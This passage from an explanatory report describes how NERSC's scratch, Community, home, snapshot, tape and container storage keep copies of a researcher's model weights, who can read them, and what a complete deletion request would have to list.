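| 18 April 2028 | Users lose access, and NERSC may remove the directory from disk |
| 4 May 2028 | The year for which NERSC keeps his home directory on disk ends |
| No date | The archived checkpoints leave the tape archive |

The ordinary purge could delete the scratch files earlier. Ben last read them on 5 October, when he archived them, so under the eight-week rule they become eligible for deletion on 30 November 2026.

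NERSC's *Community File System (CFS)* describes the steps for Community data. Under these steps, the final checkpoint stays on disk for about 15 months after the project ends, and the archived copy of the directory has no stated expiry date. For most of that time, Ben can't delete the checkpoint because he can no longer log in. A user who wants to remove weights has to delete them before the account closes, and someone who closes an account voluntarily gets no grace period.

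NERSC is stricter with containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. From the 2027 allocation year, it will remove a non-renewed project's container images and its data on Spin, the centre's platform for web services, at the end of the 60-day data-access period. For Ben's project, that would be 4 April 2027. If he had built the 16 GB of finished weights into a container image in NERSC's registry, NERSC would remove that copy then, even if his account stayed active through another project.

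### Who can read each copy

Leaving staff aside, access to Ben's files depends mainly on Unix permissions:

| Copy | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Scratch | Ben, and anyone his permissions allow |
| Community directory | By default, every member of the project |
| Community snapshots | Anyone the permissions allowed when NERSC took the snapshot |
| Home directory and its snapshots | Only Ben, under NERSC's rules |
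| Tape archive | Ben, or a whole group if he used a shared project directory |

New files in the Community directory belong to the project's group, and by default the group can read and change them, according to NERSC's *Unix File Permissions*. This means a colleague could copy or delete the final checkpoint. Users can also make Community files available on the web.

The project's leader, whom NERSC calls the principal investigator, or a deputy can also change the owner, group and group permissions of any file in the project's Community directories, using a web tool described in NERSC's *PI Toolbox*. One button makes a whole directory readable by the group. If Ben had restricted his checkpoint to himself, the leader could let everyone in the project read it without his consent, and that night's snapshot would preserve the new permissions for a week.

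Leaders can also ask NERSC to change or delete their projects' data, or move it to another NERSC file system. When a member leaves or an account expires, the leader can have the files transferred to a new owner. This lets someone clean up Ben's files after he leaves, but it also means his home directory may not stay private.

NERSC's system administrators can open and copy every file, whatever its permissions, and can act as any user. Its consultants can also act as a user to solve problems, and vendor support staff may have administrative rights. According to NERSC, administrators use these powers only in restricted situations, generally when a user asks for help or when the administrators suspect a fault or a security problem. The centre may also give files to law enforcement and cybersecurity organizations.

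After Ben first logs in to HPSS, a file named `.netrc` in his home directory stores a token that lets him reconnect without a password or one-time code. A thief who takes over his account could use the token to fetch all nine checkpoints from the archive, even though none of them is on disk. If Ben deletes the file, copies of the token remain in the home directory's snapshots for another week.

### Confidentiality and encryption

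NERSC tells users that it can't guarantee complete confidentiality and that their data are on a "semi-public system". It serves open research, and its 2019 Appropriate Use Policy prohibited producing proprietary results there. A company's secret model therefore doesn't belong at NERSC, but a university group may still keep weights there that it hasn't released yet or has decided not to release.

Users may encrypt their data but must manage the keys themselves. If Ben had encrypted the checkpoints before copying them to Community and HPSS, he could have made the copies in snapshots and on tape unreadable by destroying the key. He would have had to keep the key out of his home directory, where snapshots would preserve it for a week after he deleted it. Encryption wouldn't protect the weights while a job was using them, because the job needs them decrypted and an administrator can act as Ben.

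### What a deletion request would have to name

Ben can delete his own files on disk and in HPSS, but he needs NERSC's help with the rest. "Delete my model" would be too vague a request, because the copies are in separate systems under different names. A complete request would have to list:

- the full paths of the deleted Community and home files, with the dates of the snapshots that contain them, here 6 to 12 October
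- the paths of the nine archived checkpoints, any HTAR packages and index files, and any second copies he made in HPSS
- the labels of the tapes that held them, which he has to note from `hsi ls -V` before running `hsi rm`
- any older tape backups of his home directory, with file paths and dates
- any container images that include the weights
- copies that colleagues made, with their owners' names

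According to an old copy of NERSC's documentation, staff once needed paths and dates to restore a home file from a tape backup. They would presumably need the same details to find one for deletion. Colleagues' copies are the hardest to list because they count against the colleagues' own quotas on scratch and in HPSS, so they don't appear in Ben's usage figures.

Even with a complete list, Ben would have to take NERSC's word for several steps:

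| Step | Can Ben do it? | Can Ben check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files from disk directories | Yes, while his account is active | Yes |
| Remove snapshots early | No | Yes, in `.snapshots` |
| Delete the archived checkpoints | Yes, with `hsi rm` | Yes, but only in the catalogue |
| Overwrite or destroy the tapes | No | No |
| Clear old blocks from the drives | No | No |
| Delete old backups of his home directory | No | No |
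| Delete colleagues' copies | No, unless he has write permission | Only where he has access |

The snapshots would probably expire before staff dealt with a request to remove them early, so asking is hardly worthwhile. A removal request matters more for the tapes.

NERSC also treats any request for help as permission for staff to view the user's files if they think doing so will help solve the problem. If Ben asked the centre to delete his weights, he would therefore be allowing its staff to open them first.
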